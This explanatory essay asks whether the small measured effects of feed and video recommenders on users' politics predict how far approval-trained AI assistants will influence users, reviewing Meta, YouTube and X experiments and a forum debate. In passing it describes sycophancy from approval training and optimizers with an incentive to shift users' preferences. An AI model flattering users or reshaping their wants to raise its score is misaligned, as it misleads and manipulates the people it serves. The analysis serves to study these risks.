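# Whether the small measured effects of recommender systems predict how far conversational AI will influence its users

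## What is the argument from recommenders to AI assistants?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects existing items, such as posts, videos or products, and orders them for each user. Examples include Facebook's feed and YouTube's column of suggested videos. A conversational assistant, such as ChatGPT, is an AI system built on a language model that writes its own replies to the user. Many critics of social media expected recommenders to change what people want and believe, but most experiments have found small effects. Some people take this as a reason to expect little influence from assistants too. Others reply that assistants differ because they write their own words and fit them to the reader, so the findings on recommenders are weak evidence about assistants.

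### What each system is trained to do

A recommender chooses from an inventory of existing items. It estimates how each user would react to each item (would she click, how long would she watch, would she come back tomorrow?) and then ranks the items, without writing or altering any of them. Clicks, viewing time and return visits are forms of engagement, or measured use, and companies train recommenders on past behaviour to produce rankings that increase it. Any system trained or tuned to raise a measured score is an optimizer.

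Assistants are scored differently from recommenders. Developers first train a language model on a large, general body of text, then refine it with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (Simon and Altay, 2025, *Don't Panic Yet*). In that later stage, people show user approval, meaning that they liked a reply, by picking the better of two replies or giving one a thumbs-up. Developers often use these signals to train a reward model, which predicts the score a reply would get, and then adjust the assistant until its replies score well. Being helpful and correct raises the score, but so can sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

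In both cases, then, the score comes from human reactions, and what the system shows people can change the people reacting. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) applies the same account of manipulation to recommenders and language models, and cites studies in which changes to a recommender's algorithm affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. It also objects to earlier work that counted any significant change in preference as manipulation. People's preferences change for all sorts of reasons, many of them welcome.

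A preference change is a lasting change in what a person wants. Someone who clicks on a chess video because it is at the top of the page has made one choice. If she is looking for chess clubs a month later, her preferences have probably changed. Much of the dispute about recommenders is over whether people have observed lasting changes like this or only a large number of individual choices like the click.

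An optimizer's incentive to change its users depends on its horizon, meaning how far ahead consequences count in its score. A myopic system is scored only on the next response, so it gains nothing from making a user easier to please next month, although it may still change the user by accident. A system with a longer horizon does gain from it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that training over a long horizon gives a recommender a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They propose training a model of users on past interactions, using it to forecast before deployment how a recommender would shift preferences, and penalizing shifts outside a trusted range, for instance shifts unlike those that users would undergo without interference. Their experiments, which were simulations,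 support the claim that the incentive exists and that the resulting shifts could be estimated, but do not show how far real people's preferences would move.

### Russell's claim and Groff's doubt

The best-known version of the worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and a co-author of that paper, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media algorithms, he writes, typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell says the way to do this is to change the user, rather than just show her what she already likes, because a more predictable user is easier to supply with things she will click on. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way, so the algorithm learns to push people towards the extremes. He attributes the resurgence of fascism, among other consequences, to this process, and then asks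 readers to "imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do."

Russell's comparison between recommenders and more capable AI began as a warning that if simple algorithms did so much harm, smarter systems would do more. The optimists keep his comparison but reject his premise, because they think recommenders had little effect.

In a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Groff asked whether anyone could support the premise. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that the algorithms then in use did. He thought that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be lost in the noise and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like.

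An invented example illustrates the doubt. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of clicking on video A, which doesn't change her, and an 8% chance of clicking on video B, which makes her 0.1 percentage points more likely to click on each of the next thirty videos. Showing B instead of A loses 0.02 expected clicks now and gains 0.03 later. A myopic system shows A, and a system that counts all thirty later videos shows B. If the effect on the user were half as large, B would gain only 0.015 clicks later, so both systems would show A and neither would try to change her. In this example's terms, Groff guesses that real effects are of the smaller size.

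His point about noise is weaker for a big platform. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, distinguishing a click rate of 10.1% from one of 10.0% takes about 1.4 million later showings in each of two groups. A large company could collect that many for one video, but it would have a harder time doing so for every video in its inventory, and a learning algorithm has to separate the effects of all of them at once.

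Groff distinguished giving people information from changing their preferences, but he conceded a case that blurs the distinction. A recommender could introduce someone to a new YouTube channel and so make her more likely to click on its later videos, which would benefit the algorithm. He classed this as giving her information rather than changing her preferences, because he thought Russell was claiming that algorithms change what people want even when their information stays the same.

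In reply to Groff, a commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks feeds it to them. They may well become more extreme as a result, and click on more of it, without that change being part of why the algorithm chose the content. SamClarke objected that it makes no difference whether the algorithm "intends" the change, since training keeps whatever lowers the error, and Russell claims only that changing users is a good way to lower it. reallyeli then rephrased the point without "intends", asking whether training would have produced the same algorithm if extreme content did not make people more predictable. He guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks in the short term too.

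Russell's claim holds only if the answer is no, and nothing in the thread established that. The best factual support came from Flodorner, who pointed out that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. That method can count later rewards as well as immediate ones, which suggests some planning ahead in a real product. But Flodorner could not tell from Facebook's paper whether a myopic algorithm would have done just as well. Another commenter, nora, said the claim required human preferences to be malleable in the right way and recommenders to be strong enough to detect this. She thought both conditions likely, while Groff doubted both.

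Ozzie Gooen argued that news organizations seem to change people's preferences, so a recommender that leads people to news channels will change them too. He also found it hard to separate preferences from information; disagreement over abortion, for example, could come from either. Groff answered that news channels work by prolonged exposure. A recommender would have to suggest such videos again and again, and the clicks on all those suggestions would surely count for more in its score than any later change in the person. This reply counts against Russell's explanation of why the algorithm does what it does, but it doesn't answer Gooen's point that the person may change anyway.

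Groff proposed an experiment that would give one group of people a recommender, withhold it from another, put both in the same environment and test whether the first group had become more predictable. He suspected that it would find no effect, and thought such a result would be informative only if the experimenters had access to one of the algorithms in question and data on a platform's scale. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives reasons why outsiders can rarely run a test like this. Almost all popular platforms use proprietary recommenders, companies have an incentive not to show that their own products manipulate people, and a harmful shift in users is difficult to establish even with good data. The lack of public proof for Russell's claim is therefore weaker evidence against it than it would be if anyone could run the test.

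### Shah on side effects and tools of persuasion

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the widely read arguments against recommenders in the same year and found them poor. Several relied on the scale of the systems and on the claim that the problem would be easy to fix. Shah accepted the point about scale but saw no reason the fix should be easy, especially as many of the supposed problems seemed older than recommenders. He was most critical of an interview with Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media. The interviewer had pointed out that WhatsApp has bad outcomes despite having no recommender or advertisements, which makes it something like a control group. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and seemed to think this supported his case, although it suggests that recommenders may not be the cause of such outcomes.

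Shah thought nobody knew whether recommenders were harmful. The data he had seen did not favour the popular hypothesis, but he allowed that better arguments might exist in less widely read places. One commenter argued that companies spend billions on algorithms that keep people on their platforms, and that this was surely reason enough for concern. Shah thought it was reason only to raise the hypothesis. He wanted randomized trials and observational studies, and he complained chiefly about how confident everybody was. The same standard counts against being confident that assistants will have little influence.

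Shah usefully distinguished the claim that recommenders cause polarization as a side effect of optimizing for engagement from the concern that people might design tools explicitly for persuasion or propaganda. He was not at all confident in the first claim. He was confident that people could eventually build such tools if they tried, but was unsure whether they would try and what would follow. He had doubts about the second concern too, because AI might also counter propaganda. He speculated that human fact-checkers fall behind partly because people enjoy making controversy more than checking it, a preference an AI system would not have.

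An assistant trained on user approval falls partly on each side of Shah's distinction. Nobody needs to have built it to persuade, so any influence from its ordinary training would be a side effect, as with a recommender. But it will also write a persuasive case when an operator or user asks for one, which a recommender cannot do. Shah drew no conclusion about assistants from the weakness of the case against recommenders. He expected work on recommenders to contribute little to AI alignment, because alignment's core concern is systems that act deliberately and make plans in new situations, which recommenders do not do.

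### The inference in steps

Set out in full, the optimists' inference has three premises.

1. Recommenders are optimizers with enormous reach, and changing users could raise their scores.
2. Recommenders have nevertheless changed what their users want and believe only slightly.
3. Whatever kept the effects of recommenders small will also hold for conversational assistants.
4. Therefore conversational assistants trained on user approval will change what their users want and believe only slightly.

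Experiments mostly support premise 2. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, where the word "whatever" leaves open why recommenders had little effect. The possible causes have different implications for assistants. If recommenders had little effect because people are stubborn, the premise is plausible, since the same people now talk to assistants. If recommenders were limited by what they could show or how far ahead they optimized, a system without those limits might have a much larger effect.

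Premise 1 also depends on an unstated assumption, because the small effects are strong evidence only if recommenders were in some sense optimized to change people. If reallyeli is right that they simply served what people would click on next, they were never optimized for that, and their record shows what happens when a system influences people by accident. An optimist who uses Groff's doubt to dismiss Russell's claim therefore gives up part of the support for his own conclusion, which optimists seldom acknowledge.

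### Who argues this in print

Among published authors, Simon and Altay come closest to premise 3, although they discuss only elections and reason more from political advertising and mass media than from recommenders. In their view, mass persuasion is hard whatever the tool, and fears about generative AI are part of a recurring cycle of panics over new technology. They consider the objection that AI companions could succeed where advertisements failed, because users may come to treat them as friends or partners. They reply, in almost the same words as premise 3, that there is "no good reason to believe" companions would be exempt from the cognitive, social and institutional checks people already rely on. They also argue that the personal data a chatbot gathers from conversations will probably be incomplete and go out of date, like the data campaigns hold now.

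Simon and Altay's main argument for this is an analogy with marriage. Long-term romantic partners are about as close as people get, yet the research they review finds little sign that partners argue one another into new political views, so they see little reason to expect a chatbot to do better. The analogy holds only up to a point, because people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves less to change, and because chatbots, unlike partners, can be trained on millions of ratings of their replies. Simon and Altay also suggest that an AI companion would more likely match its user's views than oppose them, which might reinforce those views. Reinforcement is also a form of influence, but the standard measure can miss it. Researchers usually report a persuasive effect, which is the average difference in attitude between people exposed to a message and a control group,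 in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. If an assistant makes people on the left more left-wing and people on the right more right-wing, the average may not change.

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, compares fears about AI to the widespread belief that microtargeting, the use of personal data to send each voter a tailored message, had swung votes in 2016. Later research largely debunked that belief, and he thinks the myth has returned with AI. He grants that chatbots can change opinions in experiments, but he expects little effect on elections because people distrust political messages, attention is scarce and the experiments paid people to take part. The last two reasons are weaker when someone has chosen to open an assistant and ask it a question. He also singles out deeply held political beliefs as especially difficult to shift, so failure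 to shift them is weaker evidence about an assistant's influence on which product a person buys or what she thinks of her own plans.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the narrower prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They add that existing tests put too little at stake for participants, who either lose nothing or give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. The essay treats AI as continuous with earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that their views cover everything called AI, so they, at least, would put recommenders and assistants in the same category.

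*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that events are already proving the prediction false. It cites a controlled study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so Narayanan and Kapoor's caveat already covers that result. The paper also cites suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. Those cases do involve people's deepest interests, but individual cases can't show how often this happens or what would have happened without the chatbot. Even if the prediction is right, it does little to support the optimists' conclusion. An assistant can change what a person wants without asking her to act against her interests, and it doesn't need to be better at this than a trained human, because it talks to far more people.

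## How small are the measured effects of recommenders?

Premise 2, that recommenders have changed their users only slightly, rests mostly on a few large studies published since 2023. In most of them, researchers altered the feed or suggested videos for randomly chosen people, then asked them and a comparison group about politics. The two groups usually gave almost the same answers. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a difference each study could have detected and on what it compared. One recent experiment, on X (formerly Twitter), made a comparison that the others had not and found a difference.

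### Replacing the feeds on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to replace the default algorithmic feeds on both platforms with chronological ones, newest posts first, for a sample of consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) compares these users over three months with users who kept the default.

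The new feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms, and it showed them more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also showed them fewer uvcivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, issue polarization (how far apart people are on policy) or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

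But besides removing the algorithm's influence, the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy material and, on Facebook, more posts from moderate sources, which may have pushed attitudes in opposite directions. Also, only about 14% of posts in the default Facebook feed and 5% on Instagram were political.

### How a null result sets an upper bound

Researchers call a result null, or not statistically significant, when its confidence interval includes zero. They usually calculate this interval by a method that captures the true effect in 95 out of 100 experiments. A null result doesn't show that the effect is zero, but the ends of the interval serve as bounds on it, since the data make anything much larger unlikely.

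The width of the interval depends largely on how many people took part. Suppose that two groups of 100 people have the same average attitude at the end of an experiment. The interval for the difference between them still runs from about -0.28 to 0.28 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people differ from one another). With 10,000 people in each group, it runs from about -0.03 to 0.03. Researchers would report "no significant effect" in both cases, but only the larger experiment would show that the effect is small.

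The Meta experiment had enough people to estimate the effect on affective polarization precisely, with an interval of about 0.03 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. In American election surveys, the average gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one grew from about 25 points in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, a rise of roughly 1.1 standard deviations. On that scale, 0.03 standard deviations is less than one point. Two companion experiments on Facebook, one removing reshared posts and the other showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no detectable effect on affective polarization, with similarly narrow intervals. Removing reshared posts did lower people's knowledge of the news, by 0.07 standard deviations.

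A bound of less than a point is large compared with the pace of the rise in polarization that many people blame on social media. Participants answered the questions about polarization after an average of about six weeks on the new feed. If polarization had risen at an even pace since 1978, it would have grown by about 0.003 standard deviations every six weeks, a tenth of the bound. So even if feeds had caused the whole rise, the experiment would probably have missed their effect. The history of polarization gives reasons, independent of the experiment, to doubt that feeds caused it all. The rise began decades before Facebook existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it was fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet.

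### What YouTube recommends, and what that does to viewers

Critics of YouTube have claimed that its recommendations lead people to more and more extreme videos, and that these videos then make viewers more extreme.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested the part about recommendations using bots, which were automated accounts that watched videos according to fixed rules. The researchers took 125 real viewing histories, 93 of them heavy in far-right videos, from records of Americans' desktop browsing. For each history, four bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always took the top suggestion beside the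 video, one picked at random from those suggestions, and one picked at random from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had chosen. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels, and the recommendations did not become more extreme as the bots kept following them. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to videos that a centrist had watched. Within about 30 videos, the suggestions beside the video looked like a centrist's, but a few far-right videos remained on the homepage.

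These results cover only YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce what it calls borderline content. The bots also got through several months of viewing in two or three days, which may have affected what YouTube recommended. A more serious problem for premise 2 is that the method cannot detect changes in preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take the difference between what a person watched and what the recommender would have led to, and treat it as the person's own preference. But that person had already been using YouTube, and earlier recommendations may have helped form their taste for far-right videos. The bots can't reveal such an effect because they had no tastes to change. So the study is good evidence that YouTube wasn't pushing people towards extremes at the time, but it doesn't show how they came to want what they watched.

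Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the claim about viewers in four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. For three of the experiments, they built a copy of YouTube. Participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, picked the next from four recommendations, and continued through five videos. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were split two and two. Sessions averaged about 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again right after it, and the researchers scored their views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

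The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but rarely changed their opinions. The experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Only two effects on policy views were statistically significant, both in a minimum-wage experiment with participants from the polling firm YouGov. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations finished 3 points more conservative than those who got balanced ones, and the difference was 5 points among moderates who had started with a conservative video. Neither result appeared in the same experiment with participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Where the experiments found no significant effect, the bounds on its size were fairly tight. For example, the confidence interval for conservatives in the gun-control experiment ended at 4 points.

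The treatment was mild, however. Slanted recommendations raised the share of videos that people chose from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Each person made four choices, so this comes to about a quarter of an extra video per liberal and half of one per conservative. So little extra viewing seems unlikely to change anyone's mind about gun control.

Liu and colleagues also randomly assigned moderates a liberal or a conservative first video, which gave them a good check on whether their questions could detect persuasion. When the later recommendations were slanted, moderates who started with a conservative video finished more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, and some of these differences were two or three times the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. So the videos could persuade people, but making the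 recommendations somewhat more one-sided added little to that effect.

In the remaining experiment, 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, with no choice of what came next. The videos either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and the increase had no detectable effect. That counts against the idea of a "rabbit hole", in which each video prepares the viewer for a more extreme one, at least within a single sitting. Liu and colleagues point out that their sessions were long for the field. In ten years of comparable studies in the journal *PNAS*, people spent a median of 101 seconds with the persuasive material. But the critics' claim was about years of viewing, and Liu and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out effects on that scale or on a small group of especially susceptible people.

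Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, ran a longer experiment on people's own accounts. They asked 2,142 frequent YouTube users to install a browser extension for a month. For two of those weeks, the extension played videos from balanced news channels in the background for some users, so that YouTube would treat them as news watchers. YouTube recommended more news to them and they watched more of it, but Yu and colleagues found no effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, polarization or support for democratic norms.

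They also found that recommendations affected viewing more than viewing affected later recommendations. This fits poorly with Hosseinmardi and colleagues' conclusion that what people watch mostly reflects what they already prefer. Recommenders can evidently change what people watch, even if people's attitudes don't change within a month.

### Switching an algorithm on

The Meta experiment took an algorithm away from people who were already using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also studied what happens when people start using one. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Without X's involvement, Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on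 it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore moved some people to the algorithmic feed and others to the chronological one, while the rest kept the feed they had. Gauthier and colleagues compared the people who switched with those who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

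Of about 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm finished 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed, on an index of attitudes to policies and current events. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55% of it. The confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect may be slight or fairly noticeable. On single questions, 25% of the switchers thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed, and the switchers were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They also became more engaged with X.

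Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes. On the same index, the estimate was 0.017 standard deviations, slightly in the conservative direction, and the reported p-value implies an interval from about -0.03 to 0.06. If switching the algorithm off had undone the effect of switching it on, the estimate should have been near -0.12, far outside that range. The result therefore rules out a full reversal within seven weeks, at least for the people who switched off.

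Neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarization, although another experiment did shift affective polarization on X by re-ranking hostile political posts. The X and Meta experiments therefore had consistent results where they made the same comparison and measured the same outcome. The X experiment did change how people saw recent events and which policy issues they thought mattered most. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that attitudes to the parties are too rigid to move much in a few weeks.

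To find out why the two switches had such different effects, the researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed for participants who agreed. The algorithmic feed had about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one, 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. Some people who switched the algorithm on began to follow accounts it had shown them. By the end, 11.7% of those who switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

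People keep following such accounts after they switch the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues checked participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, including the feeds of people who weren't using them. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off showed no significant change in the kinds of account they followed, so they kept seeing posts from accounts it had introduced.

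The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Fewer than half of the participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed, and only about 560 of those had started on the chronological feed. The experiment also cannot separate the influence of the newly followed accounts from that of everything else the algorithm showed people during those seven weeks.

### Why switching off can miss a lasting effect

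Suppose an algorithm affects a user's attitudes in two ways. Part of the effect, *r*, comes from the current ranking and stops when the ranking does. The rest, *s*, comes from what remains afterward, such as the accounts she now follows or the arguments she remembers.

- Switching the algorithm on for a new user changes her attitude by *r* + *s*.
- Switching it off again changes her attitude by -*r*, because *s* remains.

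If *r* is zero and *s* is 0.12 standard deviations, switching the recommender on moves a user by 0.12 and switching it off has no effect, which is roughly what happened on X. The effect *s* would probably fade as people unfollow accounts and forget arguments, but seven weeks may be too short for it to fade much.

An experiment that only switches the algorithm off sets an upper bound on *r* but does not measure *s*. Many participants in the Meta experiment had probably used Facebook's algorithm for years. Any lasting effects on their opinions, or on the pages and groups they followed, were already present in both groups at the start, so comparing the groups could not show whether such effects existed. Experiments that took people off Facebook altogether, and so also cut them off from the accounts they followed, have found some political effects, as one would expect if *s* mattered.

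Another possible explanation for the X result is that users who started on the chronological feed react differently to algorithms from those who started on the algorithmic feed. Participants were randomly assigned to switch feeds or stay, but they had chosen their original feed themselves, and those on the chronological feed had rejected the default. On average, they were slightly older than the others, more likely to be white and to have been to college, and used X more often and more for hard news.

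Gauthier and colleagues tried to correct for this by reweighting each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the difference between switching on and switching off remained. But they acknowledge that traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could still explain it. If so, 0.12 standard deviations is the effect on an unusual quarter of X's active users, and the same switch might affect everyone else more or less. Since the algorithmic feed was the default, most of the people who had turned it down had probably used it before, so even this experiment may not show how an algorithm affects someone using it for the first time.

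The direction of the effect may also be specific to X in 2023. Its algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents rather than Democrats, though the sample was too small to be sure. On a platform that promoted both sides' posts equally, the same mechanism might leave the average unchanged.

None of this overturns premise 2, because 0.12 standard deviations is still a modest effect. But it does limit what we can conclude from the null results. The Meta experiment is strong evidence that people's attitudes do not depend much on which of two feeds they are currently using, but much weaker evidence that years of using an algorithmic feed have not changed those attitudes.

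### Years of use, tastes and first exposure

The longest of these experiments lasted three months, and nobody knows how to extrapolate from an effect over a few weeks to one over several years. If a feed shifted attitudes by 0.03 standard deviations every six weeks, which the Meta experiment could barely rule out, and each shift lasted, the total after five years would be 1.3 standard deviations, an enormous change. But the total would never exceed 0.03 if each shift faded before the next one came.

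The experiments also changed individuals' feeds but left the rest of the platform unchanged. In the Meta experiment, most of a participant's friends presumably stayed on the default feed and went on posting and sharing as before. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) points out that people in a control group also see what other users do in response to recommendations, so they are never wholly free of the recommender's influence. If a recommender changes people mainly by changing what everyone around them talks about, a comparison between individuals on the same platform will miss most of the effect.

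Most of the outcomes were political, and a person's politics are a small part of what she wants. Pappalardo and colleagues sorted the outcomes in 144 articles, on systems ranging from social media and online shops to maps and generative AI, into nine kinds. The kinds that concern individual users are how varied their consumption is, how much they consume, how closely it matches their existing preferences, and whether they or the items they see move towards an extreme. There is no separate category for a lasting change in someone's tastes. If a music service led a listener to love jazz, a researcher using these categories would record that she now listened to more music, or to a wider range of it.

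Yu and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a recommender has changed people's tastes. People kept watching more news after the extension stopped playing videos. They might have acquired a taste for news, but YouTube was also still recommending more of it to them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give both groups identical recommendations again and see whether one group still chose more news.

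That is close to the test that Groff proposed, but none of these experiments ran Groff's test or measured whether users had become more predictable. The test would work best on people who had not already spent years with a recommender. Such people are now scarce, since 81% of Americans use YouTube, according to Yu and colleagues.

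## What limits a system that can only rank existing content?

Premise 3 doesn't establish why recommenders had small effects. People may be hard to influence, but four features of recommenders could also have limited their effects: they can only rank existing content, their scores don't measure attitudes, they optimize over a short horizon, and they have a crude model of the user. Assistants share only some of these features, so whether recommenders' small effects predict assistants' influence depends on which features mattered.

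### A fixed inventory

*What's the Difference Between Search and Recommendation?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) explains that ranking systems combine many signals about each item into one score and sort the items by it. A recommender can therefore promote the most persuasive existing video about gun control, but it cannot make a better one or change the video to answer a particular viewer's objection.

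A simple model shows how much a system could achieve by choosing well. Suppose that each item has a persuasive effect, here the number of points by which it would move a viewer towards some position on a scale from 0 to 100, and an engagement score. Across the inventory, the persuasive effects have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and their correlation with the engagement scores is ρ. If the two are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and the average effect rises or falls in a straight line with the score), then showing a viewer the most engaging of *n* items has an expected effect of

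μ + ρσ*m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The derivation is short. An item whose engagement score is *z* standard deviations above average has an expected persuasive effect of μ + ρσ*z*, and the highest-scoring of *n* items is on average *m*(*n*) standard deviations above average.

The value of *m*(*n*) is about 1.5 for 10 items, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Suppose the inventory is balanced overall (μ = 0), σ is 1 point, and engagement is only weakly related to persuasion (ρ = 0.1). The most engaging of 1,000 items then moves a viewer by about 0.3 points.

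A larger inventory adds little to this. People have uploaded 20 billion videos to YouTube, according to Semafor's *How YouTube is navigating an AI tightrope*. For an inventory of that size, *m*(*n*) is about 6.6, so the most engaging video would move a viewer by about 0.66 points. Making the inventory twenty million times larger only doubles the effect. To reach a full point this way, YouTube would need about 7 × 10²² videos.

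A system that writes its own material can raise μ, the average effect of the texts it chooses from. If its texts move readers by 1 point on average, a single draft has that expected effect, and picking the best of several drafts adds the selection term. Whether its texts are that persuasive depends on how well it writes and on what its developers and users ask of it.

A recommender can also have a larger effect if its score correlates more strongly with how persuasive items are. If ρ were 1, the top-ranked of 1,000 items would move a viewer by 3.2 points instead of 0.3. So in this model, what the score measures limits a recommender's effect far more than the number of items it can choose from does.

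These results depend on several assumptions. If a few items are far more persuasive than a normal distribution allows, a large inventory increases persuasion by more than the formula implies, provided those items also get high engagement scores. The correlation may also weaken among the most engaging videos, which may be music videos that don't argue for anything. The formula assumes independent draws, but many videos are near-copies of one another, and most of the 20 billion don't interest any given viewer. The effective *n* is therefore much smaller, but this hardly matters because *m*(*n*) grows slowly.

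The formula also covers only one item. If each post moved a reader by 0.3 points and the effects added up, someone who scrolls past 100 posts a day would move 30 points a day, which doesn't happen. Either most posts have effects far smaller than a point, or the effects overlap, fade or cancel out. The formula is useful for comparing a larger inventory with a better-aimed score or with new writing, but it can't predict the total effect of a feed.

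Finally, the inventory is fixed while a recommender ranks it, but it changes over time. On Facebook or X, anyone with an account can add to it, and people who want an audience learn to write what ranks well. Over months or years, a recommender can therefore raise μ by changing what people write. An experiment that alters a few thousand feeds and leaves the rest unchanged cannot detect this effect.

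### A score that is not about attitudes

Engagement scores help companies find posts that people will click on, watch or share. A post can do well on all three without changing anyone's mind, in which case ρ is small. If that is why recommenders have had little effect, then ranking the same kind of posts by something closer to attitudes should have a larger effect.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted on X without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used a browser extension that re-ranked their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four.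 Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

Two experiments ran in parallel, each with its own control group. The extension left feeds unaltered for three days. For the next week, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra ones in the other, about 11 a day on average, taken from other participants' feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts made people 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Seeing more made them 2.5 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each interval comes close to zero, so neither result is strong alone. They are more convincing together because the two experiments had different participants and moved attitudes in opposite directions, as predicted.

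A week of this re-ranking therefore had a larger effect than three months of a chronological feed in the Meta experiment, where the confidence interval for affective polarization excluded changes of one point or more. The chronological feed was not designed to change how people felt about the other party.

The comparison is imperfect because Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. About a third of the posts these people saw were political, compared with 14% in Facebook's default feed, which may explain some of the difference.

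The experiment also gives some idea of ρ. Neither treatment significantly changed how long people spent on X or how often they reposted or liked posts. Flagged posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts in general got more than non-political ones. So among political posts, the quality that changed people's feelings about the other party had little to do with engagement. A system that ranks by engagement would still show more flagged posts than a neutral one, because it would show more political posts. This is consistent with a small positive ρ, at least for this attitude on X in 2024.

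*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach for longer and on more platforms. It followed 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. An extension showed each participant either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

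The five alternatives reduced the index of affective polarization by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 points, which would undo about two and a half years of its long-term rise. Only two of the five had statistically significant effects individually, of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

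These results support the idea that the choice of score matters, but they also suggest that changing it has limited benefits. Six months of re-ranking had no larger effect than Piccardi and colleagues had found after a week, so there is no sign here that small effects accumulate. This could also be because the treatments differed, or because the extension did not work on phones, where most social media use takes place. Stray and colleagues expect polarization to fall more if a platform made the same change for everyone, partly because journalists, politicians and other creators would start to write for the new algorithm, which would change the inventory as well as the ranking.

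Both teams ranked posts by qualities that they expected to affect attitudes. A more powerful score would come from measuring how much each post changed its readers, then training a system to find more posts like the most effective ones. This would bring ρ closer to 1. Neither team did this, so the two experiments don't give an upper limit on what ranking could do.

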